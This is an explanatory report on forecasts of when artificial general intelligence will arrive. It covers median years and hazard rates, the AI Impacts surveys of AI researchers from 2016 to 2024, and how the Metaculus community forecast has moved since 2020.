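# When forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, and whether their answers divide into an early and a late camp

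## What a median year for AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that in 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years away it was. Forecasts now come from forecasting websites, standing panels of experts and surveys of researchers. Most reach the public as a single number, the median year. This is the year by which a forecaster, or a pool of forecasters, gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

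Two of these medians from 2026 are twenty years apart. About 1,900 people on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast, had a combined median of November 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2050 for a standing panel of AI experts. The two groups were forecasting somewhat different events and treated the possibility that AGI never comes in different ways, and each median is one point in a very wide distribution of possible dates. One of the groups may also be badly wrong.

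### How a curve becomes a year

Suppose that at the end of 2026 an imaginary forecaster spreads her belief about AGI over the future like this:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives then | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% | 22% |
| 2030 | 9% | 31% |
| 2031 | 7% | 38% |
| 2032 | 6% | 44% |
| 2033 | 5% | 49% |
| 2034 | 4% | 53% |
| 2035 | 3% | 56% |
| 2036–2045 | 2% a year | 76% |
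| 2046–2100 | 14% in all | 90% |
| After 2100, or never | 10% | 100% |

Her median year is 2034, because the running total passes 50% during that year. Her most likely single year is 2029, but she gives AGI only a 22% chance of arriving by the end of it. The middle half of her probability lies between 2030, when the running total passes 25%, and 2045, when it passes 75%. A journalist could give her forecast as 2029, 2034 or "probably by 2045" without misquoting her.

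The median comes after the peak because the curve is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive in 2060 or 2090, so more of the probability falls after the peak than before it (a "long right tail"). This tail pulls the mean even later than the median. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, the median answer for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people gave very late years.

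Real forecasts have this shape too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, from the 10% point to the 90% point, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses this forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, worries that almost everyone who hears "four years" from such a forecaster will take it to mean three to five.

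In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median of 2034 doesn't imply that he considers the mid-2030s the most likely period. He gives the eleven years after 2034 the same total probability, 25%, as all the years up to 2027.

The yearly chances in the table are all as seen from 2026. For many arguments a different yearly number is more useful, the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. For the imaginary forecaster, 22% of the probability lies before 2030, so:

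hazard rate in 2030 = 9% ÷ (100% − 22%) ≈ 11.5%

For 2035, the same calculation gives 3% ÷ 47%, or about 6%. The chance assigned to each year can fall even when the hazard rate doesn't. A forecaster who keeps the hazard rate at 10% forever gives the first year a 10% chance, the second 9%, the third 8.1% and so on, with a median in the seventh year. Her curve has a long right tail, even though she expects no slowdown.

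### One person's doubt and many people's disagreement

The table shows an individual distribution, which is one person's probabilities across all possible arrival years. A survey also has a spread of medians, which is how far apart the respondents' median years are. Either can be bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks with a dip between them, without the other being so.

Ten forecasters could agree that AGI has a 45% chance of arriving around 2029, a 45% chance of arriving around 2050, and a 10% chance of arriving in between. They would all have the same median, somewhere in the years between, and a chart of their medians would have a single spike at a date none of them finds likely. If five forecasters were instead nearly sure of 2030 and five nearly sure of 2050, the chart of medians would have two peaks, though each forecaster would favor only one date. Averaging the ten forecasters' probability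 curves gives almost the same two-peaked curve in both cases, so readers can't tell from that curve whether the forecasters disagree with each other or each consider both periods likely.

Wide probability curves can overlap even when their medians are far apart. The Forethought essay reproduces 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for the year when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but all three curves had the same one-peaked shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlapped a good deal.

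Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attributed 49% of the total variation in their experts' forecasts to each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between forecasters. Those forecasts were about matters such as benchmark scores and AI-assisted working hours, so the split for AGI dates could well be different.

Forecasters' probabilities for a fixed year can cluster near 0 and 1 even when their median dates don't form two clusters. If people's medians were spread evenly from 2050 to 2150, and each person were fairly sure of their own date, most answers to a question about 2100 would still be near 0 or 1. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the fixed-year probabilities implied by answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He found a big cluster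 near 0 and another near 1 for the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, but no strongly bimodal pattern in any year for the automation of every task. The clusters for occupations don't by themselves show that researchers divide into an early and a late camp.

### Where "never" goes

An individual forecaster's distribution can include some probability that AGI never arrives, which has no date attached. The imaginary forecaster's median of 2034 counts all outcomes, including the 10% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. If we count only the outcomes in which AGI arrives by 2100, which make up 90% of her probability, her median becomes the year by which she gives AGI a 45% chance of having arrived, which is 2033.

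The choice hardly matters for her, but it can matter a lot for a sceptic. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no median year over all outcomes, because the median outcome is "never". The same person might have a median of 2036 *given* that AGI arrives, and would look like a moderate by that measure.

The two forecasts from 2026 differ on this point. The Metaculus median counts very late outcomes. In an earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), 1.7% of the combined probability lay beyond the end of 2199. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked its experts for the chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked them for the year, assuming that AGI would exist before 2100. The median of 2050, with a 25% point of 2039 and a 75% point of 2065, depends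 on that assumption.

Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the 50% mark over all outcomes falls in the later 2050s. This is rough, since it treats the medians of separate answers as if one expert had given them all. Still, when both forecasts cover all outcomes, the gap between them is wider than twenty years.

A forecaster can also answer "never" outright. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 4.1% of respondents ticked "never" when asked for the year of a 50% chance, and 16.5% did when asked for the year of a 90% chance. Müller and Bostrom left these people out of their averages, which matters little when they are only 4.1% of respondents. But at a 2006 conference, 41% of 123 participants answered "never" when asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and a median that left them out would describe only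 about three-fifths of the participants.

### Which AGI?

The other large source of confusion is the threshold for what counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use, from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research. The dates below are for some of the best-known thresholds.

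| Threshold | Whose forecast | Median year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2030 | Forethought |
| Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Scott Alexander | 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Full automation of remote work | Ege Erdil | 2045 | Forethought |
| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence", HLMI) | AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
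| Outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Expert panel, 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| For every occupation, machines could be built that do it better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor", FAOL) | AI researchers, 2023 | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

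Forecasters who set a higher bar for AGI don't always give a later date. Matching the best experts at virtually everything is surely harder than doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs, yet Kokotajlo's date for the first is four years earlier than Alexander's date for the second. They disagree about AI itself, and clearer definitions would not resolve that disagreement.

Isolating the effect of the threshold requires comparing answers from the same forecasters. Metaculus has a second question, about a "weakly general" system with a lower bar, and its median is September 2027, about three years before the main question's. Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032.

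The AI Impacts survey has by far the largest gap, 69 years between all tasks and all occupations. This is hard to make sense of because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Sarma and colleagues suggest at one point that the second milestone also requires economic deployment, but the wording that Adamczewski gives refers only to whether such machines "could be built". More likely, the phrasing itself shifts answers by decades, which is a reason to distrust the exact year in either row. The meaning of HLMI also varies, since Müller and Bostrom had earlier used the label for a machine that does *most* professions as well as a *typical* person.

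An AI system can exist inside a company years before most firms use it, and it may take longer still to affect jobs. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Productivity gains from electricity came to American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster than electricity did. Alexander gives even odds that once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will be doing half of them in less than ten years.

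### The two-camp claim

Many people who follow AGI forecasts believe the predicted dates fall into two groups. Hastings-Woodhouse writes in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, an October 2025 guide, that many expect AGI either before 2030 or much later. The usual reason given is that developers have made progress by using ever more computing power for training, and cannot keep increasing it at this pace for long. A cluster of machines costing $1 trillion would be near the limit of what the American economy could sustain. If AGI has not arrived by the time this growth slows, the argument goes, the chance of it arriving in any one year begins to drop. A stronger version adds that people who name a date in between soon move towards one group or the other.

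To test whether forecasters divide into two camps, this report defines the early camp as those whose median year is about 2032 or sooner, and the late camp as those whose median is 2045 or later, including those who answer "never". A median from about 2033 to 2044 is a middle date. People often call the early camp optimists and the late camp pessimists, but these labels describe only how soon they expect AGI, and many early forecasters dread it.

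The argument about computing power concerns the hazard rate, the chance per year that AGI arrives if it hasn't already, and it supports the idea of two camps less than it first appears to. Patel wrote that for AGI it is "either this decade or bust", but he immediately qualified this, saying he meant a lower probability per year afterward. He also called AGI timelines "very lognormal", and a lognormal curve has one peak and a long right tail. A second peak around 2045 or 2050 would require the hazard rate to fall after 2030 and later rise again, and running out of computing power explains only the fall.

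A drop in one person's hazard rate doesn't determine where other people's medians lie. Patel's date of 2032 is at the edge of the early camp. Alexander's is 2034. Ord's is 2038, for AI powerful enough to double the pace of science and technology and to take over the world if its goals were bad.

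## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Unlike Alexander, Ord and Patel, who write publicly about AGI dates, most people who publish AI research have never had to give reasons for theirs. The longest record of what those researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a small project that Katja Grace leads. It ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions.

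In the latest round, the researchers' pooled forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI (every task) by 2042 and of FAOL (every occupation) by 2098. The same population of researchers therefore supplied both a middle date and one far into the late camp.

### Who answers, and what they see

AI Impacts invites every author it can reach from a fixed list of publication venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. In the first two rounds these venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which brought the number of invitations to around 20,000.

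AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the latest round to people who had published at the six venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. AI Impacts ran the survey in December 2024 and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

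Grace explains and defends the survey method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025. Participants receive about $50. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse. Before launch, test respondents talked through the questions aloud while the team listened for misunderstandings.

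Each respondent is randomly assigned either the HLMI or the FAOL question, with more people getting HLMI (1,714 in 2023). A random half of respondents estimate how many years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimate the chance that it happens within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL. Each person gets the same wording throughout. Because the groups are random, a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

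### Four rounds of dates

The respondent counts below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 survey's forecast for full automation of labor (FAOL), which was 122 years away.

| Round | Response rate | Respondents | HLMI, 50% by | FAOL, 50% by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
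| 2022 | about 17% | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | about 105 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Sources give two HLMI dates for the 2022 survey, 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 37 years, or 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace 2024) describes the 2023 survey's date, 2047, as 13 years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060. Rounding is the most likely cause of the difference. Researchers answered the 2022 survey around August, so a forecast of 37 and a half years would fall in early 2060, while adding 37 to 2022 gives 2059.

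Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI shortened by eight years, so the expected date moved only about two years earlier. The date then moved about 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that. The change from two venues to six could explain part of the 13-year shift, but not the five-year shift, because the list of venues stayed the same.

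The FAOL forecast has been more erratic. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI forecast moved slightly earlier, and then 48 years earlier in the next survey. It seems unlikely that researchers' beliefs about the automation of work changed that much in both directions. The unprocessed answers look steadier. Among people asked to name the year, the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years away in 2016 and 70 years away in 2023, so the date moved 23 years earlier, from 2116 to 2093.

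### Every task and every occupation

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two questions should get about the same answer. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes the two wordings as logically equivalent, and Grace and her co-authors say much the same. If anything, HLMI should come later, because it also covers tasks that nobody does for a living.

Both of the survey's definitions include instructions to ignore adoption and anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that FAOL also requires economic deployment doesn't fit these instructions. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the explicit instruction.

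The instructions also differ. Adamczewski notes that only people asked about HLMI are told to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. People asked about FAOL could therefore be allowing for a war or an economic collapse, which would push their dates later. But in the 2023 data, the pooled chance of HLMI passes 50% in 2047, while that of FAOL reaches only 20% in 2051. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to put the chance of a civilisation-wide setback by 2051 at over 60%.

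Question order looks like a better explanation. The FAOL question follows questions about particular occupations, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher. Respondents who have just thought about automating surgery may still have its difficulties in mind when they answer, whereas the question about "every task" has no such examples before it. The wording may also matter, because "task" suggests something short and well defined, while "occupation" suggests years of training, responsibility for other people and physical presence at work. Asking the FAOL question without the occupation questions first would help to separate these two effects.

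None of this fully explains the gap. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey team still considers the reason unclear and thinks that differences in definition and wording may contribute. The gap has narrowed from about 105 years in 2022 to 56.

Most readers hear only about the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski checked the first 20 works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results, and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. Citing only the FAOL date would be equally justified, and would make AI researchers look like part of the late camp.

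### Naming a year or giving a probability

The other random split, between people who name years and people who give probabilities, also moves the answers a lot. These are the median replies from 2023, before any processing:

| | People who named the years | People who gave the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
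| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

The 50% point for HLMI is 2043 in one column and 2063 in the other. Rewording a single question shifts the date by twenty years, as much as the gap between the Metaculus crowd and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Wording also affects the forecasts for individual occupations. Half of the people who gave probabilities thought there was at least a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, while about 85% of those who named years put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner.

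Part of the reason may be that respondents asked for a year have to name one, while those asked for the chance within ten years can answer zero, as at least half did for FAOL. Sceptics who are asked for a year but want to say "never" have to enter a huge number instead, and the *mean* wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three points, and AI Impacts has to turn thousands of these triples into a single date. It begins by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers. The curve is a gamma distribution, in which the probability of arrival t years from now is proportional to

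t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it along the time axis. Software picks the k and θ that minimise the squared error, which is the sum over the three points of

(respondent's probability − curve's probability)²

Among respondents who named years for HLMI, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If these are treated as one person's forecast, a gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits them very closely, giving 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates.

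A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 almost perfectly fits the median FAOL answers from people who gave probabilities, which were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. The curve reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. The latest date in the question was 2073, so the later probabilities come only from the shape of the curve. Most people who answered this version of the FAOL question gave a low probability for 2073, so their median years are also extrapolations. The published date of 2116 is based partly on these extrapolations.

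A gamma curve can't have two peaks. If a researcher expected AGI either very soon or not for decades, with little chance in between, the fitted curve would still have a single peak or decline steadily. Even before fitting, three points are too few to show a dip, so the survey can't reveal whether individual researchers think this way.

To pool the forecasts, AI Impacts averages the chance of arrival by each future year across everyone's curves. The headline date is the year in which this average passes 50%. Averaging people's years instead would not work, because a few enormous answers would dominate the result. Even for HLMI, the mean wait for a 50% chance was 1,310 years in the raw data.

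### What the reanalysis changes

Adamczewski's study, which AI Impacts published in 2024, reanalyzes the 2023 answers. Some of the original curves fit badly. A two-parameter curve can pass through any two of a person's points, but usually not all three. The squared-error rule also counts a miss of five percentage points near certainty the same as one near 50%, though the miss near certainty is a much larger change in belief. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve reached 99.98% by then.

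He tried the log loss, a scoring rule that penalises such errors more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves, of his own proprietary design, that passes through all three points exactly. Neither changed the pooled result much, because most of the original fits were acceptable and the errors in the bad ones largely cancelled out.

The method of combining the curves matters far more. If five researchers put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 1%, 10%, 60% and 95%, the mean is 33% and the median is 10%. Adamczewski uses the median. For early years, most people give low chances and a few give high ones, so the median is below the mean. For late years, the median is above the mean because a minority of doubters lowers the mean. A median curve therefore starts lower and ends higher than a mean curve, which makes the forecast look more confident.

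He also pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, because he considers them two wordings of one question.

| 2023 answers | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

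The mean forecast for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because respondents who think it very far off or impossible pull the average down. The median doesn't depend on how extreme their answers are, and it reaches 80% in 2103.

Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median improves on the mean as "very low", and chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one pools probabilities or years. Statisticians often recommend another method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. The ordinary mean of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and that of 10% and 0.1% is 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 3.2% and 1.0%. But a single answer of exactly 0% or 100% makes its result 0% or 100%, and many respondents had given such answers.

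Merging the two questions is also open to dispute, because nobody in the survey answered a question about "all tasks or occupations", and 2073 depends on giving equal weight to two incompatible sets of answers. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts had always merged the answers of people who named years with those of people who gave probabilities, despite the large difference between them, so keeping tasks and occupations apart was also a choice. That seems fair, but it supports 2073 more as a summary of the data than as a forecast many researchers would recognise as their own. He would rather drop the single year and report that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

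### How far apart the researchers are

Any single curve hides a wide range of opinion. With both questions pooled, a quarter of the 2023 respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. For 2103, the middle half of the answers ran from 25% to 100%. When Adamczewski drew a band containing 95% of the individual curves, it covered almost the entire chart. The fitted curves from the 2022 round look similarly spread out, and *2022 AI expert survey results* notes that nearly every combination of date and probability had someone who more or less endorsed it.

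Some of this spread comes from the questions. A researcher asked about FAOL and one asked about HLMI could hold the same view and still give very different dates. But answers also varied widely among researchers who got the same question in the same wording. Of those who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, 15% said seven or fewer (2030 at the latest) and 15% said 50 or more (2073 at the earliest). In 2023, then, at least 15% of this group belonged to the early camp and up to half to the late camp. Many fell in between, since the median answer was 2043, but these percentiles don't show whether the answers had two peaks.

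### Who doesn't answer

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in December 2024 didn't reply. If researchers who take AGI seriously are more likely to answer a survey about it, and also expect it sooner, the survey's HLMI date will be earlier than the one researchers as a whole would give.

In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 round, a critic calculated that payments to participants alone had come to about $138,000. The critic suggested instead offering $100 each to perhaps 4,000 randomly chosen researchers, in the hope that a much larger share would reply. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how large the bias was likely to be. Another commenter thought that some bias was likely, but that correcting for it would probably do little except widen the range of answers.

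Grace defended the 2023 survey's 15% response rate as normal for a survey of its size. She cited an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys that invited more than 20,000 people could expect a rate near 10%. The 2024 survey's 10% is just about normal by the same standard, and a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did no worse than others, but not that the people who didn't respond would have given the same answers as those who did.

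She also has more direct evidence. About 95% of the people who answered any questions in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions irritated them. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average, and they expected HLMI earlier than others, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if every one of them had given an early date, excluding them would move the median only to the current 55th percentile.

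Much of the rest of Grace's case concerns the survey's questions about human extinction. She shows, for example, that people who had hardly thought about advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is reassuring about the risk figures, but it doesn't test the dates. In 2024 AI Impacts also asked people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did, two of them partly because they disliked the likely consequences of such research. Grace accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and that paying some people much more than $50 would help measure it. The critic had proposed something similar.

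The sample also probably under-represents researchers at the companies leading AI development, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The paper reporting the 2024 results acknowledges this and doesn't present the sample as representative of the AI industry. If company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are too late for the field as a whole. Company researchers' answers would be useful because they see unreleased systems, but they also have a stake in rapid progress through their careers and often their shares.

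A more basic objection is that knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University says in Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct* that many AI experts "don't have a good track record". Grace and her colleagues agree that AI researchers aren't expert forecasters, though they think the 2016 respondents did fairly well on specific milestones. Grace also notes that researchers' individual predictions vary so widely that most must be far wrong, even if the average is accurate. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

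The 2024 answers were also 21 months old when they appeared. AI Impacts had earlier defended releasing results before journal review on the grounds that AI surveys are much more interesting sooner than later. The delay matters more here than it would for most surveys because the HLMI date had fallen by about 13 years and then by five in the two previous gaps of fourteen months. If it had kept falling at the slower of those rates, it would have reached about 2034 by the time the results came out, still two years later than the early camp's date. No later round exists to check this, but at least one of the researchers' forecasts has already proved wrong. In 2023 they expected AI to take more than a decade to solve long-standing mathematical problems.

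## Metaculus: an open crowd's forecast since 2020

Unlike the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, forecasters on Metaculus can change their dates whenever they like, and the combined forecast moves with them. The site's main AGI question opened in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and it is still open.

### How the site works

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, and Greg Laughlin, an astrophysicist, founded Metaculus to collect forecasts on subjects from elections to epidemics. Forecasters earn points and build a record, rather than buying and selling bets as they would on a prediction market. Some forecasters are bots, and one won the site's seasonal tournament in September 2026, a first for an AI according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. By default, Metaculus leaves bots out of its combined forecasts.

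On a question about a date, each forecaster uses sliders to draw a probability curve. They can combine up to five bell-shaped curves, choosing the weight of each. Someone who expects AGI either by 2030 or after 2050 can therefore enter a curve with two peaks, which the three answers in the AI Impacts survey could not show.

Metaculus then combines everyone's latest curves. It numbers them from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest and gives each a weight proportional to

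e^√n

The community forecast is the weighted average of the curves, with newer forecasts weighted more heavily, whereas AI Impacts gives every respondent equal weight. If all of the roughly 1,900 forecasts on the main AGI question were still active, the newest 60 would have half the total weight and the newest 200 about nine-tenths. The median at any moment therefore depends mostly on recent forecasts.

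When a question resolves, scores depend on how high each person's curve was at the date when the event happened. The basic formula in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* is

log score = ln f(x)

where x is the actual date and f(x) is the height of the forecaster's curve there. A curve twice as high at the right date scores ln 2, or about 0.69, more. The rule is "proper", which means that people get the best score on average by entering what they really believe. Forecasters see two scores based on this formula. The Baseline score compares them with someone who considers every date in the range equally likely, and the Peer score compares them with everyone else who answered.

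### A model Ferrari and an Atari game

Metaculus has two main questions about the arrival of AGI, each with four conditions. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, opened in January 2020 as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* The harder one is about the first "general AI system", and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves its wording as of March 2026.

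| | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to unmask the machine | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots |
| Knowledge and language | Average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects | Score at least 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to |
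| Coding or mathematics | Solve at least 90% of a set of coding problems called APPS at the first attempt | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams |
| Physical skill or games | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions, using suitable robot hardware | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |

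In both cases a single system has to meet all four conditions, so a developer can't just combine four specialised programs. For weakly general AI, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or report on its progress in the game.

Language models have met Metaculus's knowledge condition for general AI. *Forecasting AGI*, an essay from early 2025, notes that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU. Later models passed 90%. Metaculus originally also required at least 75% in every subject, but by March 2026 it counted only the average.

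The coding condition is harder to check, because developers rarely report APPS scores. GPT-4 scored 22%. The essay's guess was that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, would score more than 50%, because it had solved 71.7% of another set of software problems on which GPT-4 solved 22.4%. Coding models have since improved so much that errors in the APPS problems may now be a bigger obstacle than lack of skill.

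Whether an AI passes the Turing test depends partly on whether someone chooses to run it. Ordinary chatbots are not built to pass for human, and a judge could expose one by asking how to make a chemical weapon and getting the standard polite refusal. A company would need to train a system to impersonate a person for two hours, then organise a test that satisfies Metaculus' administrators, though one success would be enough.

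The robotics condition is probably the reason the forecast date is not earlier. *Forecasting AGI* gave this explanation in 2025, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, also describes robotics as lagging. A single demonstration would meet this condition too, but the robot has to work on its own from instructions written for people.

The easier question is also flawed, because it could stay open long after AI has every ability on the list. It would be hard to establish that a leading model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams, since companies train their models on much of the public internet and seldom disclose exactly what the training data included.

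Other forecasts on the site suggest that the main question's date is much later than its users' expectations of AI in general would imply. In July 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 3 September 2027. A smaller group of 357 forecasters gave a median of 28 months from that point to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups can't strictly be added, but taken at face value, these forecasts put superintelligence before a machine that can chat, code and assemble a model car, as the main question requires.

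### From about 2070 to 2030

In 2020 the main question's median was about 50 years away, according to 80,000 Hours. It later fell steeply, rose by about three years and then fell again.

| When | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | about 2070 | | 80,000 Hours |
| Before February 2025 | 1,421 | November 2031 | June 2027 to April 2042 | Metaculus |
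| By February 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| By August 2025 | 1,741 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 | Metaculus |
| End of October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Metaculus |
| Mid-March 2026 | about 1,800 | September 2032 | | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | about 1,900 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

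The median's largest move, from about 2070 to the early 2030s, happened over a period that included the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. 80,000 Hours says ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates, and the date for HLMI given by researchers in the AI Impacts survey also moved much earlier at about that time. Because the two groups are so different, a shared cause is likely. But nobody has shown how much of the change on Metaculus came from people changing their minds and how much from new people joining. Newcomers drawn in by ChatGPT could have moved the median by themselves.

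The link with o3 is weaker. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, with large gains in coding and science. Soon afterwards, *Forecasting AGI* found a median around the middle of 2030, more than a year earlier than the November 2031 reading. But the median could already have been falling before the announcement, and the readings are too far apart in time to tell.

No single piece of news explains the rise to June 2033. Many people found GPT-5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but the median had already reached July 2032 by about then. The median drifts later automatically, because every month without AGI removes the earliest part of the curve, but a rise of three years in less than a year is much more than drift. 80,000 Hours still reported a median of 2033 in February 2026, just outside the early camp.

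The crowd's forecast then dropped back into the early camp's range, and nearly two years of that fall came between mid-March and July. Coding agents had improved quickly just beforehand. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give this as a main reason for changing their minds. Over that winter, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a leading AI company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had doubled faster than all three expected. It is a reasonable guess that the improvement in coding agents also moved the Metaculus crowd's forecast earlier.

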